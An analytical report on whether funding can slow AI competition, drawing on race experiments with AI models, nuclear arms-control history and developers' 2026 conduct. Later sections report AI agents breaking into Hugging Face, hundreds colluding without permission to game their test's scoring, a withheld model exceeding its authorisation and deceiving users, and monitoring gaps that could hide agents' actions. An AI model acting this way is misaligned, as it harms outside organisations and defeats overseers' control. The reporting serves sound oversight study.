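In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), again including Han, gave the same race to AI models and added versions with three, four and five companies. They tested seven model endpoints (specific models as offered by a provider) and recorded how often each chose Unsafe and how it reacted to its rivals.

The researchers first tested the models' understanding of the game with 41 questions about the rules, the state of the race and the payoffs. Models that recalled the rules well sometimes gave wrong answers about the state of the race or miscalculated their expected payoffs. Giving the models the correct arithmetic changed some of their later choices, as did changing the required answer format while keeping the game the same.

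The models had no common strategy. Two models that chose Unsafe about equally often could react quite differently to a rival's move or to being behind. Unsafe choices didn't rise or fall steadily as the number of companies grew, and the pattern depended on the model.

The larger races are also hard to compare with the small ones because the companies split a fixed benefit each round. If everyone chooses Safe, each company earns 1 unit a round in a two-company race but loses 0.2 in a five-company race. Adding a company therefore changes the rewards for caution as well as the number of rivals.

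A funder could use AI agents to test hundreds of policies for very little money. But if rewording a question can change a model's choice, an apparent effect of a subsidy might come from how the prompt describes the subsidy. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models, prompts and settings they tested.

### How an experiment could test funding

Researchers could easily add a subsidy to the race that Domingos and Han designed. Half the pairs would receive a payment for every Safe choice, and the other half would play under the original rules. Researchers would then compare how often the two groups chose Unsafe.

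Under the game's rules, a small subsidy would probably achieve little. A donor who paid 1.4 units for each Safe choice would fully cover what a careful player gives up in that round. But in a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, a player facing a rival who always chooses Safe could gain 44 units by choosing Unsafe once without the subsidy and about 43 with it. The gain barely changes because nearly all of it comes from winning the prize outright instead of sharing it. To remove this incentive, the donor would have to pay about 44 units for each Safe choice, or almost 400 to one player over the whole race, which is nearly four times the prize.

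Dividing the prize differently would be far cheaper. If the winner got 53 units and the loser 47, the same player would gain almost nothing from one Unsafe choice. In this game, a promise to share the winnings therefore encourages caution more than paying for precautions does. Real developers compete for revenue and influence, which are harder to divide. If a rival retaliated, a single Unsafe choice would also be less profitable than calculated here.

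The experiment also gives funders reason to doubt that better information alone will calm a race. After every round, players could see each other's last choice, progress and accumulated risk, which is more than any AI developer knows about its competitors. They still chose Unsafe about 58% of the time. But they were anonymous and couldn't make binding agreements, so the result is little evidence about inspections that back up a promise. Domingos and Han suggest testing commitments, monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns next. The Future of Life Institute helped pay for the first experiment, and at a few pounds per player, a follow-up would cost a donor very little.

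## The nuclear precedent

The United States and the Soviet Union could have destroyed each other, whereas players in a laboratory race risk only a few pounds. For decades, foundations, rich individuals and governments paid to make the nuclear rivalry less dangerous. Some of the money probably helped, most clearly in securing Soviet weapons after the Cold War. But it didn't stop the arms race. The world's stock of warheads kept growing until 1986, when it reached about 70,000.

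### The Pugwash conferences

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was much larger than expected. Its fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The next year Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met at the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton's estate in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The Pugwash conferences became a regular unofficial channel between East and West.

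Eaton paid for three of the first five conferences. He was friendly with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, which made the scientists look less neutral. According to the historian Carola Sachse, the American organisers were angry when newspapers quoted Eaton in September 1960 on where the next conference would be. The scientists broke with him and then struggled to replace his money.

The sums were small. According to Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, the American branch of Pugwash thought it needed $50,000 for 1963, or about $410,000 in 2019 money, and in most years it operated on roughly half that. The Ford Foundation later gave it about $20,000 a year for a time. These figures leave out much of the cost because, according to Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, national science academies paid for the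 conferences their countries hosted in the 1960s.

Admirers credit Pugwash with a part in the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The literature review that Karnofsky summarises cites people closely involved in the negotiations who said the conferences had helped. But Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* describes the treaty as arranged in haste after the Cuban missile crisis. The American, Soviet and British leaders had apparently wanted a wider ban for years. In 1962 Soviet and American scientists at Pugwash proposed sealed automatic stations to detect underground tests, but the governments couldn't agree on inspections, so the treaty left underground testing legal.

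Pugwash has a better claim to have influenced the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. American scientists had argued to their Soviet colleagues that missile defences would push each side to build more missiles to overwhelm the other's. Soviet leaders rejected this argument in 1967 but later accepted strict limits. They might have changed their minds anyway once they considered the cost of competing with an American system.

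Kraft and colleagues find Pugwash's influence hard to assess because its work was informal and many relevant documents are still secret. They think it arguably changed the climate of opinion and may also have affected policy directly. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in a book on the organisation, call its effect on world politics "modest". Mikhail Gorbachev told Joseph Rotblat, who ran Pugwash for many years, that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views on nuclear weapons. This testimony is valuable, but Gorbachev had reason to be generous to Rotblat.

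Karnofsky saw Pugwash as an impressive possible success for philanthropy, but doubted that donors could find similar bargains now. He thought charitable giving had grown so much since the 1960s that the organizers of similar meetings could probably raise $500,000 a year with little trouble.

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed that each country would have three seismic stations around its main nuclear test site. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) says the aim was to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban. The Carnegie Corporation, the MacArthur Foundation and the W. Alton Jones Foundation supported NRDC's verification experiments.

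An underground explosion sends waves through the rock. Some of the weaker ones fade before they reach distant instruments, so a nearby station can detect smaller tests. Fourteen American scientists went to the Soviet site in September 1987 and, with Soviet colleagues, set off three large chemical explosions to measure the stations' sensitivity.

The project moved quickly because the Soviet leadership wanted it. Gorbachev had stopped Soviet tests in 1985 and was urging the United States to do the same. According to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, researchers from three American universities set up the first station on 9 July 1986, six weeks after the agreement. In a decision of the same day, *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), the Soviet leadership told the foreign ministry to inform the Americans that the government supported the scientists.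 The Reagan administration had little wish to do this work because it opposed a test ban, so a private American group did it.

Soviet support had limits. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that Moscow hadn't decided whether to let the Americans monitor any tests it held after its moratorium ended, so at first the stations could only help confirm that the Soviet Union wasn't testing.

*Советско-американский проект*, a Russian history of the project by Amramina and Pilipenko, claims that the project restarted stalled talks on nuclear testing. It says the project showed that both sides could monitor underground tests, and that the Soviet Union had kept to an agreed limit of 150 kilotons, which some Americans had accused it of breaking. In 1988 the two governments measured each other's explosions, and in 1990 they finally brought the treaty containing that limit into force. The scientists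 had made it harder to argue that monitoring was impossible. It is less clear that they caused the treaty to take effect, because relations between the governments were improving anyway. It is even less clear that they ended testing, since the United States continued until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

### The Nunn-Lugar programme

By late 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up, with about 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. American foundations had been funding research on how the United States and the Soviet Union could work together to reduce nuclear dangers. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (2012) traces one influential report, *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, to a task force it funded through the Brookings Institution. The MacArthur Foundation had also given Brookings $5 million over five years.

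*Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013) reconstructs what happened next. Senator Sam Nunn visited Moscow after a failed coup that August and came home worried about who would control the weapons. He and Congressman Les Aspin proposed using defence money for humanitarian aid and for dismantling weapons, but had to withdraw the plan for lack of support. Carnegie's president then arranged for Ashton Carter of Harvard, the report's main author, to brief Nunn and Republican Senator Richard Lugar. On 21 November Carter briefed a larger group of senators over breakfast. Several who had opposed the first plan changed their minds, and Congress passed a new version within weeks.

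The law let the Pentagon spend $400 million in its first year on destroying and securing Soviet weapons, according to the Cato Institute, a think tank that criticised the programme. Soskis lists the results by 2009:

| Weapons dismantled or eliminated | Number |
|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads | 7,514 |
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | 768 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 651 |
| Bombers | 155 |
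| Nuclear submarines | 32 |

Work to secure leftover nuclear material lasted longer. The NTI, a non-profit that Nunn co-founded, reports that between 2005 and 2012 a joint operation secured about a dozen bombs' worth of plutonium at the Kazakh site where NRDC had put its seismometers. The operation cost $150 million, or roughly $12.5 million per bomb's worth.

This is the best case for philanthropy in the nuclear record, but the claim is mainly that it sped up the law. Soskis thinks Nunn might have got a similar law through without the report, but almost certainly later. Even a few months could have mattered a great deal while a nuclear power was collapsing. One of the histories he reviews gives more credit to Soviet officials and experts who came to Washington and asked for help.

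The grants also supported people who later ran the programme. Carter and William Perry, whose research Carnegie had also funded, went to the Pentagon, where Perry became defence secretary. The U.S. Department of Defense notes that Jane Wales, the Carnegie officer who funded Carter's work, later joined the National Security Council.

But Nunn-Lugar came when the race was almost over. One side was asking the other for help, so nobody had to be persuaded to stop competing. Some critics feared that American aid would free Russian money for new weapons. A donor who pays for an AI developer's safety work faces a similar problem if the developer then spends its own money on developing AI faster.

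### MacArthur's withdrawal

The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* reports that the foundation spent $460 million on nuclear security over three decades, then $100 million between 2015 and 2020. The later money had the ambitious goal of ending the production of material for nuclear weapons and eliminating existing stocks by 2025.

In 2021 MacArthur announced that it would leave the field after $30 million of final grants. A consultancy it had hired to study the strategy produced the *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis*. The Arms Control Association, itself a grantee, reported in *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* that the board accepted that its grantees had achieved a lot but no longer saw a route to the 2025 goal. The MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* similarly says the goals would not be met in time. The withdrawal is therefore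 evidence against that goal, but only weakly against nuclear grants in general.

Philanthropic funding for nuclear issues was already falling before MacArthur's last grants ended. It fell from $83.7 million in 2018 to $27.2 million in 2021, according to totals from a database of peace and security grants given in *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on a forecasting site. Some of that fall may reflect when funders recorded large grants that covered several years.

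In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022), Toma expected MacArthur's exit to leave a gap of about $5 million a year, even after counting new donors such as Longview. She argued that filling the gap wouldn't be enough, partly because small, restricted grants give researchers less freedom to try new approaches. In April 2025, Carnegie, Longview, Founders Pledge and another funder launched a joint fund of $10.2 million over two years, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). That is $5.1 million a year, about the size of the gap Toma expected, though some of it may not have been new money.

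Nobody has shown that the cuts made nuclear war more likely. Neither China's decision to expand its arsenal nor Russia's decision to go to war in Ukraine depended on an American foundation. Krepon argues in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* that philanthropy has "enabled and sustained" arms control since the 1970s, but the Wilson Center, a research institute, calls the evidence for foundations' policy success "often fragmentary".

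AI safety now has far more money. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than the $313 million total for all nuclear grants in the database from 2016 to 2021. But the field depends heavily on one funder, which could change its mind as MacArthur did.

### When the money helped

The cases suggest that private money helps most when leaders already want an agreement, when each side can check the other, and when few governments are involved.

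| Effort | Did leaders want it? | Could they check it? | Main governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 test ban | Yes | Yes, but they disagreed about underground tests | 3 |
| 1972 limits on missile defences | Yes, eventually | Yes, with satellites | 2 |
| 1986 seismic stations | The Soviet Union did; the US government opposed a test ban | The project was meant to show that they could | 2 |
| Nunn-Lugar | Yes | Yes, American contractors did some of the work | 5 |

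The 1963 test ban treaty comes close to a controlled comparison, because the same three governments discussed tests above and below ground at the same time. They banned tests in the atmosphere, which they trusted their ability to detect, but underground tests were harder to detect and stayed legal. Verification wasn't the only difference, since underground testing also let them develop new weapons.

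von Hippel (2025), in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, adds that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged. Fallout had alarmed people around the world before 1963. Most American voters already expect AI to do more harm than good, but they don't necessarily want an agreement with China.

These conditions come from famous cases, most of them successes. Donors also paid for many meetings and reports that historians have had little reason to study. If some of those efforts met the same conditions and failed, the conditions are less useful for predicting success than the famous cases suggest.

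### Whether the comparison holds for AI

Governments owned the nuclear weapons, so a leader who signed a treaty could order the armed forces to obey it. Private companies build the most advanced AI, and a government may need new laws before it can make them comply with a treaty. That is a serious obstacle, though only a few companies are involved and governments already regulate private companies in other dangerous industries.

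AI also makes money, whereas a missile earns its owner nothing and scrapping it saves the cost of maintaining it. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in one quarter of 2026, so limiting its models could be very expensive. Nuclear power may be a better comparison than nuclear weapons, because countries can run profitable reactors while international inspectors check that they don't divert the fuel to bombs.

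The nuclear agreements were slow. Six years passed between the first Pugwash conference and the 1963 treaty, and the 150-kiloton limit, signed in 1974, took 16 years to come into force. An AI agreement that took that long might limit systems that developers no longer wanted to build. Even a more recent limit on computing power could soon become too loose as algorithms improve.

The largest difference between nuclear weapons and AI may be that nuclear weapons are easier to count. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, so other countries can detect it without the cooperation of the country responsible. Training an AI model uses a lot of electricity, but the electricity use doesn't show what the computers are doing. An inspector can watch workers cut up a bomber, but can't be sure that a deleted model has no copies elsewhere. Chips and data centres are much easier to count than software, which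 is why much of the research on verifying AI agreements concentrates on them.

Some people still find the nuclear precedent useful. OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the world might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. That agency also inspired the deal that Stafford and Trager model. Supporters can also point out that rivals may both fear losing control of AI, much as Washington and Moscow both feared a loss of control over Soviet weapons in 1991.

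The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor share Perry World House's doubts about arms control for AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they oppose restricting AI to a few trusted hands, the way governments restrict nuclear weapons, because they think such limits would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power. They prefer to make society better able to withstand misuse and accidents.

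The critics argue persuasively against copying nuclear treaties, but their objections matter less for the kind of work Carnegie funded before 1991. Carnegie supported people who understood the problem and had a plan ready when senators suddenly needed one. AI donors could do the same, but they would have to keep paying to update the plan, since nobody knows when leaders will want it.

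## How developers have behaved

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace of AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed the idea. This was encouraging for funders, because in the nuclear cases private money helped most when leaders already wanted restraint. Developers also gave outside testers much more access than in 2024, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training over the summer. But Anthropic had dropped its promise to stop unilaterally if its safeguards fell short, and developers kept releasing powerful new models quickly. The pauses look more like a response to accidents than a sign of weaker competition.

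### Testers' time and access

In 2024 the American and British institutes ran their first joint test of a model before its release. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes gave answers that its safeguards should have blocked. A year later CAISI, the American institute, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate websites for its users. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an attack that used both flaws and worked about half the time. Although CAISI had early access, it attacked the released version, so its findings could make the product safer but couldn't delay its launch.

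Testers gained more access but had less time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with a later model, o3. People who knew about the tests blamed competition, while OpenAI said automation had made testing more efficient. Both explanations may be right, but one tester told the newspaper that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were found only after two months.

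Even a long test just before release can miss important dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that a company's staff often use a model long before the public does. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, and a model may behave differently if it can tell that someone is testing it. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it hopes to work inside developers as an evaluator. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, which supports the argument.

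METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had already tried a more thorough approach. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR also reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI automating AI research. It published that review in May (METR, 2026) and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match. The review probably improved Anthropic's written argument, but it came too late to delay the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model it covered.

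Amodei proposed going further by embedding outside evaluators in developers, with access like an employee's. They reached Anthropic a month later. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. Six METR staff have office space, company hardware and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic plans three levels of access:

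| Level | What evaluators can examine | Who controls publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A narrow question | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio, on chemical and biological weapons |
| 2 | More of Anthropic's information | Anthropic can redact, and evaluators can object publicly | None named so far |
| 3 | Roughly what an employee can | Similar to level 2 | METR |

METR's terms with Anthropic are better than evaluators had feared. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. Under these terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or practices.

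Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't own its shares or depend on it financially, but it still chooses them. One is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Accenture helps its clients adopt Claude, so it has more to lose than METR from a damaging report.

Other developers also promised employee-like access in September, but METR's team at Anthropic is the clearest case of a developer keeping that promise. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators may not achieve much if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. METR has no power to make Anthropic wait, although it can embarrass the company. According to NDTV, AI companies promote outside evaluators as a way to advance safely without slowing down. If the companies are right, embedded evaluators could make AI safer while the race continues at the same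 speed.

### Promises kept and dropped

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded leading AI companies to promise outside testing, better security and other precautions. Jennifer Wang and colleagues later scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept these promises. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security they didn't describe publicly, so the scores partly measure openness.

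The commitments companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 are more relevant to racing. Sixteen companies, and later four more, promised to publish a safety framework and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the framework's limits. By METR's count, 12 companies had published a framework by the end of 2025. But each company sets its own limits, so it can keep the promise by choosing lenient ones.

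Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google had called the first version experimental, which let people use it before the safety document was public.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses a panel of experts to grade developers on their safety practices. These are the overall grades from three editions:

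| Developer | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |

None of these grades fell, but the institute changed some of its criteria between editions, which may explain part of the improvement. In both 2025 editions, no company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people. Published policies also raise a company's grade, and a company can improve them while releasing models faster. All three editions appeared before Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026.

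Developers have both tightened and loosened their frameworks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. OpenAI also moved the risk of AI persuasion out of the framework. The new version allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce this and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger, but the clause made its precautions depend partly on those of its least careful competitor.

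Anthropic promised in 2023 to define the fourth level of its safety standards before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic's policy still lacked the detailed warning signs it had promised for level four. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one set thresholds for level four. This is weak evidence of racing, because Anthropic applied the stricter protections the new model needed.

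The change in February 2026 is much stronger evidence of competitive pressure. Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards didn't keep up with its models, whatever its rivals did. The new policy drops that promise for cases where Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were speeding ahead. The new policy fits badly with the Seoul commitments, which made no exception for a close race.

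Anthropic's pledge no longer applies when a rival is close behind, which is when it was most valuable. The company's defenders can argue that a promise it would have broken under pressure was worth little. The new policy also requires regular risk reports that METR and others can check.

Laws may replace some of these promises. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework to show how its practices match California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI can change its own policies whenever it likes, but it must still meet its legal duties even if a competitor releases a better model.

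### The pauses and the model OpenAI withheld

OpenAI's conduct since July 2026 is the best evidence that a frontier developer will accept delays for safety. The work it stopped was mostly reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for doing them well.

| What OpenAI stopped | Its stated reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on new models meant for release, for two weeks | The Hugging Face breach, and signs that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking | It announced the pause on 18 August |
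| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | It still had the run on hold on 18 August |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | A research model gained limited internet access | It resumed both on 1 October, after 11 days |
| The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised task | It was still holding the model back on 18 November |

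Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, after disclosing that its own models had broken into outside organisations' systems.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards. A new system watches models that use tools and is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of spotting something worrying. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. With a fixed amount of computing, OpenAI could therefore do about a sixth less of that work (1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.83).

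The two-week pause and the 11-day pause add up to 25 days. In Gan's model of three developers, the pace that was best for all of them took 51 months longer than the race. The model's numbers are hypothetical, but 25 days is still a small delay. OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead could matter more if it continues.

The pauses were also hard for outsiders to follow or check. OpenAI had said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), and it alone decided when it had met that condition. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used teams of AI agents to attack its own defences and fixed the weaknesses they found. OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that training had restarted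 three weeks earlier. A competitor willing to pause for as long as OpenAI did would have struggled to know when to resume, which is the slow-detection problem that Fudenberg and Koh describe.

OpenAI gave up a planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation or for how it reported its actions to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model was less likely than earlier ones to give up when a task became difficult, and Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within limits. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, adds that it was more prone to deception. He gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

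OpenAI had less to lose by scrapping the release than it might seem. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, and it said others would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Customers also don't want a model that exceeds its instructions, so the decision was partly ordinary quality control. Holding back a model that customers wanted and OpenAI considered ready, to give outsiders time to test it, would be better evidence of restraint.

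### The pace of releases and spending

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) claims that the company's new requirements slow down releases. OpenAI now requires safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. A model also has to pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal use to public release. These requirements plausibly take time to meet.

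But releases can come faster than before even if precautions have delayed them. OpenAI took 29 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. This comparison is rough, because version numbers are partly marketing and OpenAI released many models in between, but it does at least show that the new precautions haven't returned OpenAI to its 2023 pace.

Spending doesn't suggest that the race is easing either. During 2026, the largest technology companies raised the capital spending plans described earlier. Much of that money pays for computers that serve existing customers, so spending could rise even without a race. But a company that expected a long slowdown would have less reason to order so many chips.

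The calls to slow down don't contradict this, because a chief executive caught in the prisoner's dilemma described at the start could sincerely ask everybody to slow down while continuing to race. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, coordination within the industry, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first, which slows it down the least. Staff who signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier" also showed that they wanted a change, though signing a statement doesn't delay a model.

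Other powerful people oppose any slowdown. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, dismisses warnings of extinction as "doomsday narratives", and David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, thinks companies should manage the risks themselves, CBS News reports. Others worry that China would overtake the United States if it slowed down. A cautious developer that expects rivals and governments to act on such views has reason to fear that others will keep going if it slows down.

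### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher under contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents had done and why. METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

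OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. The investigators found that about 1,200 of them had communicated without permission, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Some joined even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their test's automated scoring worked. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident a "major warning shot" on her blog, Planned Obsolescence.

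The investigation covered only what the agents did and how they reasoned, not OpenAI's own inquiry or its planned fixes. The three investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts to study, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations to examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work. Such investigations could take weeks or months.

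METR took no payment from OpenAI, but accepted free use of its models worth about $400,000 for the investigation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from cases noted in the text. It also admits that its drafting and editing were affected by thoughts about whether a harsh report would discourage other developers from inviting investigators. METR stands by its conclusions, but the admission shows how much a private evaluator depends on the companies it examines.

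Philanthropy paid for much of this capacity. METR's listed supporters include Schmidt Sciences, Astralis, Longview's pooled funds, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Audacious Project, which pools gifts from wealthy donors. It also received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. METR refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. Redwood depends heavily on Coefficient, which gave it the large grants described earlier. Cotra used to work at Coefficient.

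### Why OpenAI slowed down

OpenAI's head of research, Mia Glaese, said that "everything that we’re doing" was intended to prevent another incident like the breach, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*. The order of events supports her explanation. OpenAI restricted its agents immediately after the breach, before METR's team arrived on 29 July, and the September pause followed another incident. METR's spring pilot had covered four developers, and the two known to have paused training later, OpenAI and Anthropic, had both disclosed break-ins by their own models.

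Four companies are too few to settle the question. OpenAI and Anthropic may also have had the models that were best at hacking. Both were founded partly out of concern about dangerous AI, so they might have been the first to pause anyway.

OpenAI had another reason besides the breach to tighten Astra's training in August. It had preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. Its framework requires strong safeguards during the development of a model at that level, so OpenAI would have had to tighten the training even if no agent had attacked Hugging Face. Donors may have influenced this indirectly. In 2023 METR, then part of another philanthropically funded research group, helped to develop the idea behind safety frameworks like OpenAI's. Without that work, OpenAI might not have had such a threshold, though it would still have had good reasons to be careful with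 a model that might be dangerously good at hacking.

Fear of regulation better explains some of the documents and publicity. OpenAI wrote its governance framework with Californian and European law in mind. One day before AI executives were due to meet Trump, it confirmed that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, though the Wall Street Journal had already reported this. The EU's new powers over general-purpose models were due to begin on 2 August, about two weeks before OpenAI announced its first pause. But Trump opposed stronger guardrails, and a company that only wanted to impress regulators could have chosen something less disruptive than stopping research. The effect of this fear is also hard to separate from that of the breach, because the breach made regulation more likely.

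The case that funded scrutiny caused the pauses is weaker. Earlier in 2026, a pilot review by METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions from monitoring. OpenAI is not known to have paused training over them at the time. It has since told the evaluators that it patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. METR's report on the breach came out after OpenAI had announced its first pause. But the investigators shared earlier drafts with OpenAI, which drew on their work for its own report, so they may have privately influenced some of the changes.

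Funding for outside scrutiny more plausibly helped put evaluators inside developers' offices. When developers decided in September that they wanted outsiders there, METR already had experienced staff and a published method, and had worked with four of the developers. It was in a similar position to the researchers Carnegie had supported before the Soviet Union broke up. Commercial security firms could have investigated the break-in, but few could have analysed why hundreds of AI agents joined it.

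None of these explanations can be tested properly, because the funding reached every comparable developer. By 2026 every American frontier developer was working alongside funded evaluators, public institutes and published frameworks. Chinese developers had less contact with them but also had different laws, customers and access to chips. Developers also copy one another, so a grant that changed one company's practices might have changed the others' too.

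A pause after an accident also does not show that competition has weakened. In the two-country model, an accident raises leaders' estimate of *c*, the shared loss from hurrying, but leaves competitive pressure unchanged. The higher estimate can make an agreement possible between rivals that trust each other. But a company may also pause only long enough to repair its defences, then hurry to make up the lost time. OpenAI's pauses fit that pattern so far. Its new monitoring and safety reviews will be better evidence of restraint if it keeps them when a rival is ahead and the breach is no longer in the news.

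## How states have behaved

Amodei and Altman both asked for slower AI development in September 2026, but only governments could make every competitor slow down. Governments talk about AI far more than they did before 2023. The United States and China have agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but none of their agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. The US government tightened its restrictions on chips shortly before the two countries' presidents met in November.

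### Attention to AI and attention to catastrophe

Researchers usually measure policy attention by counting words, bills, hearings or national strategies. The 2025 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics, counted 1,889 mentions of artificial intelligence in the records of national legislatures across 75 countries in 2024. That was 21% more than in 2023 and more than nine times as many as in 2016. American states passed 131 laws on AI in 2024, up from 49 the year before.

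These counts depend heavily on the method. The 2024 edition gave 2,175 mentions for 2023, but the next edition gave only 1,557 for the same year, presumably because it covered different countries or records. Attention therefore appears to have fallen in 2024 if the 2023 figure is taken from the earlier edition and the 2024 figure from the later one.

The count also gives equal weight to legislators who want more data centres and those who fear a catastrophe. In autumn 2023 the leaders of the US Senate held nine private forums on AI. One covered alignment and doomsday scenarios, while others dealt with jobs, elections, copyright and national security. In May 2024 the senators who organised them published a roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and development, so in this case more attention led to a request for faster progress.

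National strategies are just as ambiguous. The Trump administration called its 2025 plan *Winning the Race*, but it also supports research on understanding and controlling AI systems. China's 2025 "AI Plus" policy is mostly about spreading AI through the economy, which fits Rendall and colleagues' doubts that China is racing for superintelligence. Counting strategies would not capture these differences, so it would be more useful to count proposals that would require developers to test, wait or stop, and to record how many became law.

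### From Bletchley to New Delhi

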